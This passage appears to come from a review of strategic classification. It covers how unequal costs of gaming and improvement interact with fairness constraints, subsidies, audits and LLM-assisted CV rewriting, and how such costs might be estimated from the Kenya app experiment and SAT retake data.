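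In the main simulation, gaming costs 0.2 of the value of acceptance and improvement costs 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, gaming raises a score by 0.07 to 0.45, and improvement raises an unqualified person's score by 0.45 to 0.85. Someone just below the cutoff prefers gaming because it costs 0.1 less and will probably be enough. At about 0.12 below the cutoff, the chance that gaming falls short reaches 10 per cent, and for lower scores improvement is the better choice. Improvement remains worthwhile down to about 0.71 below the cutoff.

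If the cutoff is 0.6, an unqualified person with a score of 0.25 does best by improving, because gaming would probably leave her short. If the decision-maker lowers her group's cutoff to 0.3 to raise its selection rate, gaming is certain to get her in and costs less than improving. Someone with a score of 0.4 would also have improved under the higher cutoff, but now gets in without doing anything. A higher cutoff for the advantaged group gives more of its members a reason to improve.

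Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove this pattern for cases where a fairness constraint raises the advantaged group's cutoff and lowers the other group's, as long as both cutoffs stay in the range where a stricter cutoff produces more improvement. The proof also covers a decision-maker who anticipates how people will respond. In their simulations, such a decision-maker largely avoids the loss.

These simulations use American credit scores, with 34 per cent of Black borrowers and 76 per cent of white borrowers initially qualified. A lender that ignores how borrowers respond to its cutoffs tries to equalise selection rates using the old scores, which requires a much lower cutoff for Black borrowers. Many of them then get loans without improving, and fewer end up qualified than if the lender had imposed no fairness constraint. A lender that anticipates these responses expects improvement to bring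 the selection rates closer together, so it has to lower the cutoff for Black borrowers only a little, and they keep most of their incentive to improve.

The size of this effect depends on improvement having a low cost and raising scores a lot. The researchers cite evidence that improvement raises credit scores by 45 to 85 points, but enter this as 0.45 to 0.85 on their scale from 0 to 1. American scores usually run from 300 to 850, so even 85 points is about 15 per cent of the range. In a version with four racial groups, nearly everyone ends up qualified when the lender anticipates responses, which makes equal selection rates easy to achieve. When the researchers set the cost of gaming at 0.1 and the cost of improvement at 0.9, nobody improves. A lender that anticipates responses then has to change its cutoffs much more to satisfy the constraint, and more unqualified Black borrowers game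 the rule.

The notation allows costs and the effects of effort to differ between groups, but the analysis sets them equal. The disparities therefore come from the groups' initial scores and qualification rates. The cost of improving also does not depend on how far someone is from the cutoff. It is the same for someone 0.4 short as for someone 0.05 short, and the distance affects only their chances of success.

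Suppose that, in this model, improvement cost one group 0.6 instead of 0.3, while gaming still cost 0.2. Unqualified members of that group would game the rule if they were up to about 0.23 below the cutoff, instead of 0.12, and would not try to improve if they were more than about 0.62 below it, instead of 0.71. Gaming would replace most of the lost improvement, so the group could look less honest when in fact improvement cost it more. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh leave cases with unequal costs to future work.

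### Limiting the difference in incentives

Efthymiou and colleagues respond to this problem by constraining incentives directly. An outside party, such as a regulator, gives each feature a desirability score dᵢ that reflects how much it wants people to improve that feature. The decision-maker then chooses the most accurate rule for which

Σᵢ dᵢ |e₁ᵢ − e₂ᵢ| ≤ β.

Here e₁ᵢ and e₂ᵢ are the efforts that members of groups 1 and 2 put into feature i, and β is the largest difference the decision-maker will tolerate. As in the earlier model with quadratic costs and no cutoff, effort depends on the rule's weights, the group's costs and any spillovers between features. It can also depend on what each group has learned about the rule from its peers.

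In one of the paper's examples, the groups differ only in their costs, with every change costing group 2 twice as much as group 1. The two features have desirability scores of 1 and 0.75, and the most accurate rule gives each a weight of 0.5. The table shows the best rule under each of three limits and lists effort on the first feature, then the second.

| Limit β | Weights | Lower-cost group's effort | Higher-cost group's effort | Accuracy loss |
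|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 or more | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4375 | 0.22, 0.29 | 0.44, 0.58 | 0.22, 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |

Under a common rule, the higher-cost group always makes half the effort of the other, so the difference between them can shrink only if both groups do less. Halving the permitted difference therefore halves each group's total desirable effort, and permitting no difference leaves a rule that ignores both features. This is another form of levelling down, and higher stakes for the higher-cost group would avoid it. If the groups' costs were closer together on one desirable feature than on another, the decision-maker could also preserve more of the effort by putting more weight on that feature.

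The researchers also consider a one-sided limit, which prevents a privileged group from having stronger incentives than the other group but allows the reverse. This limit makes the best rule harder to compute. It would not help in the example, where the lower-cost group has the stronger incentives under any rule that rewards either feature.

The accuracy loss in the table is the squared distance between the weights of the chosen rule and those of the most accurate one, w*. If w* is within the permitted size for a rule, and the limit is tight enough that every rule satisfying it is too, the loss is at most

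[H · ‖(Mw* − β1)₊‖]².

The matrix M expresses the limit as linear constraints, one for each combination of signs. The part in double bars measures how far w* exceeds those constraints, ignoring any that it satisfies. The Hoffman constant H converts that excess into an upper bound on the distance from w* to the nearest permitted rule. When the limit in the example is 0.4375, the bound on the loss is 0.17 and the actual loss is 0.12. The paper also gives a more general bound that does not depend on β, but that bound is always at least 4, so it is of little use for a loss this small.

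The distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Efthymiou and colleagues define accuracy by squared prediction error, but their proof treats this as equal to the distance between weights. The two are equal only under special conditions on the features people present. For example, changing the weight on a feature that barely varies may have little effect on predictions.

#### The Adult and Taiwan experiments

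The first experiment uses the Adult dataset of American census records, with eight features and a rule that predicts income. The desirable features are education, occupation and class of worker. The researchers split people in three ways: at age 35, by whether they came from a western country, and by whether they had at least a high-school education. Each group knows how the rule behaves along only five main directions in its own data. One version of the experiment gives both groups the same costs of changing features, and another doubles every cost for one group.

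With equal costs, the split by education loses the most accuracy under a tight limit and recovers most slowly as the limit loosens. The education groups differ most on the features that the limit covers, so the decision-maker has to give up some of the most useful predictors. Doubling one group's costs also substantially reduces accuracy for the other two splits, but only under the tightest limits, and they still recover much faster than the split by education. In this version, unequal costs affect every desirable feature, while the additional difference between the education groups is concentrated on those features.

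The second experiment predicts default from Taiwanese credit-card data, with splits by age, education and marital status. The desirable features are payment history, bill payments and education. Accuracy recovers quickly in all three splits. The overlap in what the groups know about the rule is 0.93 for the age split and about 0.80 for the other two, where 1 means that both groups know the same directions. But there are only six features and each group knows five directions, so the overlap could not have been below 0.80. This left little room for differences in information, which may explain why the limit did less harm here than in the census data. The bounds that account for the shape of the constraint follow the actual accuracy losses fairly closely, while some of the bounds on lost welfare hardly change with β.

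In both experiments, the researchers chose the costs instead of estimating them, and in the census experiment they also drew the strength of spillovers between features at random. The results support the claim that a limit on incentives reduces accuracy most when group differences are in the desirable features, but they do not show how much accuracy a real lender would lose.

### Unequal effort when costs are equal

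Two groups can also improve at different rates even when their costs are the same. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model workers who decide whether to invest in skills before they apply for jobs. The cost of investing varies between people but has the same distribution in both groups. Employers see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test of her skills. If they believe that few members of a group have invested, they demand stronger evidence from that group. This can reduce the reward for investing, so fewer members invest, which confirms the employers' belief.

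In an invented example, a job is worth 1 and workers' costs of investing are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The test result is pass, fail or unclear. Workers who have invested pass 40 per cent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Those who have not invested get an unclear result 30 per cent of the time and otherwise fail. An unqualified worker costs an employer twice as much as a qualified one brings in, so employers hire people with unclear results only if at least two thirds of them are qualified.

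| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe have invested | 70% | 40% |
| Share of unclear results from qualified workers | 82% | 57% |
| Decision on unclear results | Hire | Reject |
| Chance of a job after investing | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a job without investing | 30% | 0% |
| Gain from investing, before its cost | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share that invests | 70% | 40% |

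Both beliefs are correct, and no employer gains by acting differently. An observer who knew only the investment rates, and assumed that everyone gained 0.7 from investing, would conclude that costs in the second group ran up to 1.75 instead of 1. Unequal effort alone therefore does not prove unequal costs. The gap here could close without lower costs. If all employers began hiring second-group workers with unclear results and kept doing so, 70 per cent of that group would invest too, and employers would recoup the cost of the new policy.

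Coate and Loury also consider requiring employers to hire from both groups at the same rate. In the example, employers initially hire 79 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. Suppose the second group makes up a tenth of applicants. Employers may meet the requirement by hiring second-group workers with unclear results, and then investment rises to 70 per cent and the stereotype disappears. But they may instead remain pessimistic and fill the quota by hiring four in seven of the second-group workers who fail the test. A worker who has not invested then has a 70 per cent chance of a job, so investing gains her only 0.3. In this outcome, which Coate and Loury call patronising, employers hire 79 per cent of both groups, but only 30 per cent of the second group invests. That is fewer than before the requirement, and the employers' low opinion of the group is again correct.

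## What happens when the higher-cost group is subsidised

A university that turns away qualified applicants because preparation costs them too much could pay part of that cost. Hu and colleagues find cases where only the university benefits from such a subsidy. Even the applicants who receive it can end up worse off, because the university may raise its cutoff at the same time. Their model again treats all preparation as gaming.

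### A longer reach and a stricter cutoff

The university chooses a cutoff σ and a share β between 0 and 1. A member of the higher-cost group B who moves from x to σ pays β(c_B(σ) − c_B(x)), and the university pays the rest. Members of the lower-cost group A pay their full cost. The university minimises the penalty for its mistakes plus its spending on subsidies, weighted by λ. Its admission rule ignores group membership, but it has to know who belongs to group B to pay the subsidy.

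The subsidy has two opposing effects on group B. It lengthens the group's reach, which is 1/(8β) at a cost of 8 per unit, so subsidising half the cost doubles reach from 0.125 to 0.25. But it also gives the university a reason to raise the cutoff. A higher cutoff keeps out unqualified members of group A, and with the subsidy it excludes fewer qualified members of group B than it otherwise would. Everyone below the new cutoff then has further to go to reach it.

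In Hu and colleagues' main example, scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the groups are the same size, every mistake counts as 1, and λ is 0.75. The cost functions are c_A(x) = 8√x + x and c_B(x) = 12√x. Applicants are qualified from a score of 0.4 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

Without a subsidy, the university chooses the cutoff that is exactly right for group B:

12√σ = 12√0.3 + 1, so σ ≈ 0.398.

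Its only mistake is to accept members of group A who start between 0.272 and 0.4. With a subsidy, it switches to the cutoff that is exactly right for group A:

8√σ + σ = 8√0.4 + 0.4 + 1, so σ ≈ 0.546.

It also pays 44.2 per cent of group B's costs, which leaves β = 0.558. The lowest starting score from which a member of group B can now get in solves

0.558 × 12(√0.546 − √x) = 1, so x ≈ 0.348.

The university now wrongly rejects members of group B who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Its mistakes fall from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent of all applicants, and its total penalty, including the subsidy, falls from 0.064 to 0.052 per applicant.

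The table shows what applicants gain, after paying their share of the cost.

| Starting score | Group A, without / with subsidy | Group B, without / with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.40 / 0 | 0.22 / 0 |
| 0.37 | 0.79 / 0 | 0.73 / 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 1 / 0.36 | 1 / 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The unqualified members of group A who used to get places no longer do. Its qualified members who start below 0.546 still get in, but they now pay for it, up to the full value of a place. In group B, qualified applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.348 lose their places. Those who start between 0.348 and 0.546 keep theirs but pay more, even with the subsidy. For example, an applicant who starts at 0.37 used to pay 0.27 and now pays 0.88.

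If the university had kept its cutoff at 0.398, the subsidy would have lowered group B's effective cutoff from 0.3 to 0.232. If the university had raised its cutoff to 0.546 without a subsidy, group B's effective cutoff would have risen to 0.430. With both the subsidy and the higher cutoff, group B's effective cutoff is 0.348.

### How general the result is

The theorem proves only that such cases exist, but the reason nobody in group B gains in the example applies much more widely. An applicant at her group's effective cutoff gains nothing, because changing her features costs her as much as a place is worth. Applicants who start higher gain by the amount their cost is lower, and with a subsidy each unit of cost they avoid saves them only a fraction β of that unit. So if the subsidy doesn't lower the group's effective cutoff, gains in group B start at the same point or higher and grow more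 slowly, and nobody in the group can be better off than without the subsidy.

A university whose cutoff already classifies group B perfectly has no reason to lower the group's effective cutoff, because it would be paying to admit unqualified people. So if it would choose this cutoff without a subsidy, any proportional subsidy it finds worthwhile comes with a higher cutoff and benefits nobody in either group. As shown earlier, universities choose the cutoff that is right for group B when the group is large, when wrong rejections are heavily penalised, or when extra points cost less higher up the scale.

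The main example also gives the groups different true levels, 0.4 and 0.3, so it does not isolate the effect of costs. But a subsidy can make some group B applicants pay more even when the groups differ only in costs. Suppose applicants in both groups are qualified from 0.4. With the subsidy, group B pays 78 per cent of its costs, and the university raises its cutoff from 0.512 to 0.546. The group's effective cutoff stays at 0.4, but an applicant who starts at 0.45 pays 0.64 instead of 0.54.

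A subsidy can help in the running example, where the groups also differ only in cost. If λ is 0.5, the university does best by paying half of group B's costs and publishing a cutoff of 0.75, which together remove all its mistakes. Without a subsidy, the university does equally well with any cutoff from 0.625 to 0.75, so whether group B gains from the subsidy depends on which of these cutoffs the university would have used.

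| Policy | Group A: admitted, average gain | Group B: admitted, average gain | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.625, no subsidy | 62.5%, 0.500 | 50%, 0.438 | 12.5% of A wrongly accepted |
| Cutoff 0.75, no subsidy | 50%, 0.375 | 37.5%, 0.313 | 12.5% of B wrongly rejected |
| Cutoff 0.75, half paid | 50%, 0.375 | 50%, 0.375 | None |
| Cutoff 0.625, half paid | 62.5%, 0.500 | 62.5%, 0.500 | 12.5% of each wrongly accepted |

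The university's best policy gives places to qualified members of group B and harms nobody, compared with a cutoff of 0.75 and no subsidy. Compared with a cutoff of 0.625 and no subsidy, it makes both groups worse off on average and benefits only the university.

Hu and colleagues add two examples with linear costs of 3 and 4 per unit, again with true levels of 0.4 and 0.3. Neither adds much support. In the first, the university pays only 0.6 per cent of group B's costs and raises its cutoff from 0.55 to 0.552, and the subsidy saves it about as much as it spends. In the second, the university aims to make equal numbers of mistakes in the two groups when there is no subsidy, but minimises its total penalty when there is one, so some of the harm may come from the change of aim. It also pays 19 per cent of group B's costs in this example. Under the accounting that reproduces the figures in the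 main example, it would do better to pay 42 per cent and make no mistakes, and some members of group B would then gain.

The university could also offer a flat subsidy, which covers each person's costs up to a fixed amount. The paper states a weaker result for this case, that both groups can be worse off on average although some individuals gain. In the running example, a flat subsidy of 1 with a cutoff of 0.75 also removes all mistakes. Each member of group B then pays what she would have paid under a cutoff of 0.625 without a subsidy, because the extra distance costs 1 and the subsidy covers it. Group B does better than when the university pays half its costs, but the university spends 0.188 per member of the group instead of 0.125.

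### Keeping the cutoff where it was

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose that the decision-maker keep classifying people in the same way while it subsidises them. If the cutoff cannot rise, a subsidy can only help group B and does not affect group A. A university that would have used 0.75 in the running example loses nothing by promising this, since 0.75 is also its best cutoff with the subsidy. But one that would have used 0.625 would pay for the subsidy and make twice as many mistakes. The promise matters most in this second case, but the university would need some reason other than accuracy to keep it.

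The model also covers only money, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that time, information and social access are often the real barriers. Even when a course is free, many people may not use it, as the ACT trial showed.

### If nobody could change their features

Hu and colleagues also show that the university and, on average, both groups may be better off if no one can manipulate their features. In their second linear example, the university would then use a cutoff of 0.35 and misjudge 5 per cent of applicants, compared with 9 per cent when applicants can respond and receive no subsidy. Average gains would be 0.65 in both groups, compared with 0.53 in group A and 0.49 in group B. Some unqualified members of group A would still be worse off because they would lose their places.

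Even on average, the two groups can differ in whether manipulation makes them better off. In the running example without manipulation, the university would publish a cutoff of 0.5, make no mistakes and give each group an average gain of 0.5. Group A gets the same average gain when people can manipulate and the cutoff is 0.625. If group B's costs were more than twice group A's and the university used the cutoff that is right for group B, group A's average gain would be higher with manipulation than without it.

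### Subsidies for genuine improvement

If the subsidised effort makes people more qualified, the university has less reason to offset the subsidy with a stricter cutoff. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models a lender that uses a fixed rule and can advise rejected applicants on how to qualify. Applicants can follow the advice or copy the profile of someone the lender would accept. Because applicants share what they learn, the lender often withholds advice to prevent copying. A subsidy that lowers the cost of improvement, but not of copying, leads more people to improve. It also narrows the gap between groups in the extra costs they bear when the lender withholds advice.

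A subsidy that goes to everyone can backfire when it is small. In experiments with data on law students, incomes and credit, strong subsidies greatly reduced the gaps between groups, but weaker ones could widen the gap in how many people improved. This happened because only people whose costs were already low could use the weaker subsidies, and these people were mostly from the advantaged group. The running example shows a similar effect from costs alone. Paying half of everyone's costs doubles the groups' reaches from 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.5 and 0.25, so the difference between them also doubles.

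Targeting the subsidy avoids this problem but may affect the other group. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) considers people who invest in becoming qualified and a decision-maker who responds to how many do. Subsidising the higher-cost group raises its investment in every stable outcome, but in some of them the other group invests less than before. A subsidy may also fail to get people to apply. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), people decide whether applying is worth the cost, and the decision-maker's rule influences that choice. When the rule must select all groups at equal rates, a subsidised group applies only if including it does not reduce the accuracy the decision-maker could achieve.

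### Changing costs by design

A decision-maker may be able to change costs without paying anyone. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) gives the example of a bank that counts an applicant's credit cards when deciding on a loan. If the bank also issues cards, its fees and eligibility rules affect the cost of getting another one. The paper's method chooses the decision rule and the cost function together, minimising prediction errors plus a penalty for moving costs away from their original level.

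They tested this on artificial data with two features, only one of which separated qualified from unqualified people. Under the original costs, people could raise the informative feature at no cost by lowering the other, and the best rule was 72 per cent accurate. When the method could also adjust the costs, it made the informative feature much more costly to change, and accuracy rose to 97 per cent. The model has no groups, and this objective leaves out the burden on people. The same framework can include a term for that burden. In a separate test on credit data with fixed costs, giving the term a little weight reduced burdens with almost no loss of accuracy.

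With two groups, raising the lower-cost group's costs can leave both groups better off than subsidising the other group. Suppose the university in the running example could raise group A's cost from 4 to 8 per unit, perhaps by limiting test retakes if group A takes most of them. A cutoff of 0.625 would then classify everyone correctly, and each group's average gain would be 0.438, compared with 0.375 under the subsidy that also removes all mistakes. Both groups would spend less on gaming. But if preparation produced real learning, the higher cost would also reduce learning in group A.

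Audits can also raise the cost of gaming. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses a case in which qualified people are already at the top of a scale, so the decision-maker can't raise the cutoff to keep out people who fake their scores. In that case, a perfect audit recovers the whole benefit of correct decisions. Most of that gain disappears if the scale has room for a cutoff that separates the two types. In the running example, no single cutoff works for both groups, but an expected penalty of 1 for any manipulation would deter everyone and allow a cutoff of 0.5. Real audits make mistakes, and Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies partly because large fines can fall on honest people.

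### Unequal access to language models in hiring

Employers face a related problem when applicants use language models to rewrite their CVs. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer give every applicant the benefit of a good model. The employer uses its own model to rewrite each CV it receives, scores both versions, and accepts the applicant if either passes the cutoff.

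In their model, two groups have the same distribution of original CVs, but the privileged group has access to a better language model. Rewriting a CV leaves qualifications and experience unchanged but replaces features of style, such as vocabulary and grammar, with random new values that depend on the language model. One language model is better than another if, for every CV, it is at least as likely to produce high values. Applicants submit either the original or the rewritten CV, whichever scores higher, and the employer can't tell who has used a language model or which one. The employer chooses the cutoff score that accepts as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones.

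Consider a CV that would fail without rewriting. Let a_P and a_U be the chances that it passes after a rewrite by the privileged group's model and by the other group's, and let h be the chance that it passes after a rewrite by the employer's. With one ticket, the gap between the groups' chances of acceptance is a_P − a_U. With two, an applicant fails only if both rewrites fail, so the gap becomes

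(1 − h)(a_P − a_U).

If the chances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the acceptance rates rise from 60 and 20 per cent to 80 and 60 per cent, and the gap halves.

This guarantee requires the best cutoff to stay the same under both schemes, which rules out the effect that made subsidies harmful above. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cutoff stays the same if the employer's model is no better than the privileged group's. A better model could lift unqualified applicants to scores they could not otherwise reach, and the employer would then have to raise its cutoff.

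They also consider repeating the employer's rewrite many times, which shrinks the gap exponentially towards zero if the employer's model is at least as good as the privileged group's. This condition and the earlier one can both hold only if the two models are equally good. Repetition also works only if unqualified applicants have no chance of passing. If an unqualified applicant had a 2 per cent chance with each independent rewrite, ten rewrites would give her an 18 per cent chance.

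The experiments used 520 real CVs from the technology sector, half from designers and half from project managers, and an open-source program that scores CVs against a job advertisement. An applicant counted as qualified if her occupation matched the job. The researchers assigned CVs to the two groups at random. The employer and the privileged group used GPT-4o, while the other group had a weaker model or none. Each cell in the table gives the result with one ticket, then with two.

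| Job | Other group's model | Qualified applicants accepted | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% / 14% | 10 / 5 |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% / 11% | 9 / 8 |
| Project manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% / 13% | 4 / 3 |
| Designer | None | 22% / 38% | 27 / 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% / 30% | 15 / 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% / 36% | 0 / −1 |

The scheme helps most when the other group has no model. The gap is already small when that group has GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these gap sizes may not apply to today's free and paid services. Even with two tickets, the employer rejects most qualified applicants, because it sets its cutoff high enough to exclude almost all applicants from the wrong occupation.

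In practice, the cutoff rose slightly, from 84.3 to 86.1 on a scale of 100, in a test where the employer and the other group both used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers attribute this to high-scoring unqualified applicants whose CVs no model had rewritten before the employer rewrote them. When they redrew the groups at random for each trial, the cutoff rose by only about 0.5. They consider both rises too small to affect their conclusions.

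In this model, the groups have unequal quality of access. Rewriting is free for everyone, and the groups differ only in how much it improves their CVs. Price may explain why some applicants lack the better rewriting tool, but the model doesn't include the decision to buy it. The results therefore don't show how many applicants would switch if someone subsidised a subscription.

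## What is known about real cost differences, and how to estimate them

A decision-maker who wants to set a separate cutoff for each group, or pay a subsidy of the right size, needs to know how much the groups' costs differ. Most studies of unequal costs assume this number. Milli and colleagues tried several cost ratios on credit scores, Keswani and Celis doubled Black people's costs in census data, and Bong uses the authorised-user card as an illustration, without data on who can get one. Researchers often assume the differences between individuals too. One robustness test in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) draws each person's cost sensitivity at random between 0.5 and 2, so one person's costs can be up to four times another's.

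Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) write in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they know of no earlier work that estimated a rule that accounts for how people respond to it, put the rule into use and evaluated it under real manipulation. They had already reported their own field experiment in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

### A field experiment in Kenya

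The experiment used a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. It imitated lending apps that use such data to decide who gets credit. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app offered each of them a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent, up to 250 shillings.

Björkegren and colleagues assumed quadratic costs, so a payment of β per unit changes a person's behaviour by γβ/α, where α is the difficulty of the behaviour and γ is her gaming ability. They measured this change by comparing her behaviour in paid and unpaid weeks, so differences in starting behaviour are not mistaken for differences in cost.

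Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra US cent paid per text, and called about 0.5 more people during working hours for each extra cent paid per person called. People who reported advanced technical skills changed their behaviour about 10 per cent more than others for the same payment. Once unexplained differences are included, manipulation was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

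Under a cutoff, these differences would matter less, because reach under a quadratic cost is proportional to the square root of γ. A 10 per cent advantage in ability would extend reach by about 5 per cent, and a 2.5-fold advantage by 58 per cent.

The 2.5-fold figure also depends on how the researchers scaled their data. To limit noise and outliers, they multiplied each person's unexplained deviation by 0.005, choosing this factor so that they would have to cap fewer than 5 per cent of the values. A different factor could have given a much wider or narrower spread.

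The 10 per cent difference is closer to a real cost difference between groups. Everyone discussed how to change each kind of behaviour, which should have reduced differences in knowledge. But the model included only one observed characteristic, technical skill, so it doesn't estimate differences by income, sex or education. Comparing income groups this way would also be difficult, because a poorer person may work harder for the same 3 shillings if she needs them more, and the model would record this as a lower cost.

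The estimates were good enough to improve decisions. In the 2025 version, revealing a standard rule to participants reduced its performance by 23 per cent, while revealing one that allowed for manipulation costs reduced performance by 9.3 per cent. But knowing people's costs does not necessarily help those with high costs. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a decision-maker may want to use features that suitable people can change and unsuitable people cannot. Suitable people with high costs would then look unsuitable because they had not changed those features.

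### Who retakes the SAT

The best large-scale figures on how people respond to a real selection rule come from SAT retaking. *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, 2020) analysed nearly 14 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014. Only 54 per cent took the test more than once, although about three quarters of the four-year colleges that used SAT scores said they considered only a student's best result.

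Low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely than high-income students to retake the test. Black, Hispanic and Native American students together were 9 points less likely than white students to retake it, and income explained only part of that gap. Asian American students were 12 points more likely than white students to retake it.

The fee is not a simple explanation for the income gap. Each test cost about $40 to $60, but eligible low-income students could have the fee waived for the first two. Students who used a waiver retook the test more often, which suggests that the fee deters some people. It may also mean that the best-informed and most motivated students ask for waivers, since a school counsellor or community organisation has to confirm their eligibility.

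Low-income students also seem to have more to gain from a second attempt. To measure the effect of retaking, Goodman and colleagues compared students whose first scores fell just below a multiple of 100 with those whose scores fell just above. Those just below were slightly more likely to try again, apparently because people pay too much attention to the first digits of a number. For students who retook for this reason, a second attempt raised the score that most colleges use by about 90 points out of 2400. It also raised their chance of enrolling in a four-year college by 13 percentage points overall and by 30 percentage points for low-income students.

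Higher costs could explain why students with more to gain retake less, but so could a weaker desire to attend a four-year college or a mistaken belief that retaking would not help. Goodman and colleagues leave all three possibilities open for the income gap, and think that students in general undervalue retaking relative to its costs, which appear small. The retake rates therefore show that groups behave differently but do not measure differences in their costs, and the same is true of the Brookings figures on test preparation by social class.

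Part of the racial gap has more to do with timing. More than 40 per cent of the Black, Hispanic and Native American students first took the SAT in their last year of high school, compared with just over 20 per cent of white and Asian students. By then, few test dates remain before college applications are due. Taking the first test earlier would help students who run out of dates to retake it, whereas a lower fee would not.

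Even if unequal costs explained all the differences in retaking, they would account for only a small part of the gaps in college enrolment. Goodman and colleagues estimate that equal retake rates would close up to 10 per cent of the income gap and up to 7 per cent of the racial gap in four-year enrolment among high-school graduates.

### Why responses alone do not reveal costs

Suppose a researcher sees only the scores that applicants present after the university has published a cutoff of 0.7. Applicants who raise their scores stop at the cutoff, so they form a spike at 0.7. If a group's starting scores have density f just below the cutoff and its members have a reach of r, the share of the group in the spike is

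spike = f × r.

Suppose the spike contains 25 per cent of the first group and 12.5 per cent of the second. If both groups have a density of 1, their reaches are 0.25 and 0.125, and their costs are 4 and 8 per unit, as in the running example. But the same spike would appear if both groups had a reach of 0.125 and the first group were twice as dense just below the cutoff. We therefore can't distinguish cost-function bias from feature bias by the size of the spike alone.

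In the running example, everyone in the lower-cost group within reach of the cutoff has moved up to it, so nobody in that group presents a score between 0.45 and 0.7. The width of this empty interval is the group's reach, which is another clue to its costs. In practice, the interval is not empty, because some people never respond and costs vary within groups. The table shows two invented populations in which some people can respond and the rest have no reach.

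| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting density from 0.45 to 0.575 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Starting density from 0.575 to 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Starting density elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| Share who can respond | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Reach of those who can | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Presented density from 0.45 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share who present exactly 0.7 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The two populations present exactly the same scores, although people who can respond are able to change their scores by up to twice as much in one as in the other. More applicants would not help the researcher tell the populations apart, so she needs a different kind of data.

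Scores recorded before anyone knew about the rule would be enough, because they give the density directly, and dividing the spike by the density gives the reach. The unpaid weeks in Kenya served this purpose. Such records are not always available. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) considers applicants who arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order. The decision-maker could try rejecting everyone for a while so that nobody had a reason to change their features, but the people who arrived in that period might not resemble those who came later.

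Changing the cutoff can also distinguish the two explanations. If the university raises its cutoff from 0.7 to 0.75, the effective cutoff also rises by 0.05, and the selection rate falls by 0.05 times the density there. A fall of 5 percentage points implies a density of 1, and a fall of 10 points implies a density of 2. If the spike is 25 per cent, the reach is 0.25 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. This calculation assumes that the density is about the same throughout the range and that neither the applicants nor their costs change with the cutoff. The density is uneven in the table's populations, but raising the cutoff would still distinguish them, because the selection rate would fall from 42.5 per cent to 37.5 per cent in Population 1 and to 35.8 per cent in Population 2.

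A change in price can help as well, but it has to be the right kind. Halving everyone's costs doubles every reach and therefore doubles the spike, whatever the density. A fixed discount of s per unit of score has a larger effect on people whose costs are low. With a straight-line cost of c per unit and an even density, the spike grows from N₀ to N₁, and

c = s × N₁ / (N₁ − N₀).

Suppose the discount is 1 per unit, measured, like the costs, as a share of the value of a place. If the spike grows from 25 to 33.3 per cent, the cost before the discount is 4 per unit; if it grows only to 28.6 per cent, the cost is 8. An SAT fee waiver is a fixed discount on each attempt, but students decide whether to apply for one, so comparing students who applied with those who did not mixes the effect of the price with other differences between them. Giving waivers to randomly selected students would avoid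 this.

### Learning a good rule without learning the costs

Some methods let a decision-maker find an accurate rule without learning anyone's costs. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) study a decision-maker who publishes a new rule in each round and then meets one person. People may differ in both their starting features and their cost functions, but the decision-maker sees only the features each person presents and, afterwards, whether that person was qualified.

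The method aims to keep down what Dong and colleagues call Stackelberg regret:

Σ loss(βₜ, response to βₜ) − min over β of Σ loss(β, response to β).

Here βₜ is the rule in round t. The second sum is for the best single rule the decision-maker could have used throughout, and it accounts for how people would have responded to that rule. Dong and colleagues prove that average regret shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Their proof requires costs that rise more than proportionally with distance, as quadratic costs do, so it does not cover the constant cost per unit in the running example. People in their model also gain from every increase in their score, with no cutoff at which they stop.

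The guarantee covers only the total loss, which can be low even if most of the mistakes fall on one small group. Dong and colleagues also assume that only unqualified people change their features, as when spammers disguise their emails and ordinary senders do not. The model therefore has no social burden, because qualified people incur no cost to get accepted.

A decision-maker who uses a cutoff and doesn't know applicants' costs has trouble learning from mistakes. When an unqualified applicant gets in, the rule may weight the features wrongly, or the decision-maker may have underestimated how far people can move. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a standard learning algorithm can switch between two rules forever, even when a perfect rule exists. Their own method adjusts the rule and the cost estimate together and makes a limited number of mistakes, but it assumes everyone has the same costs.

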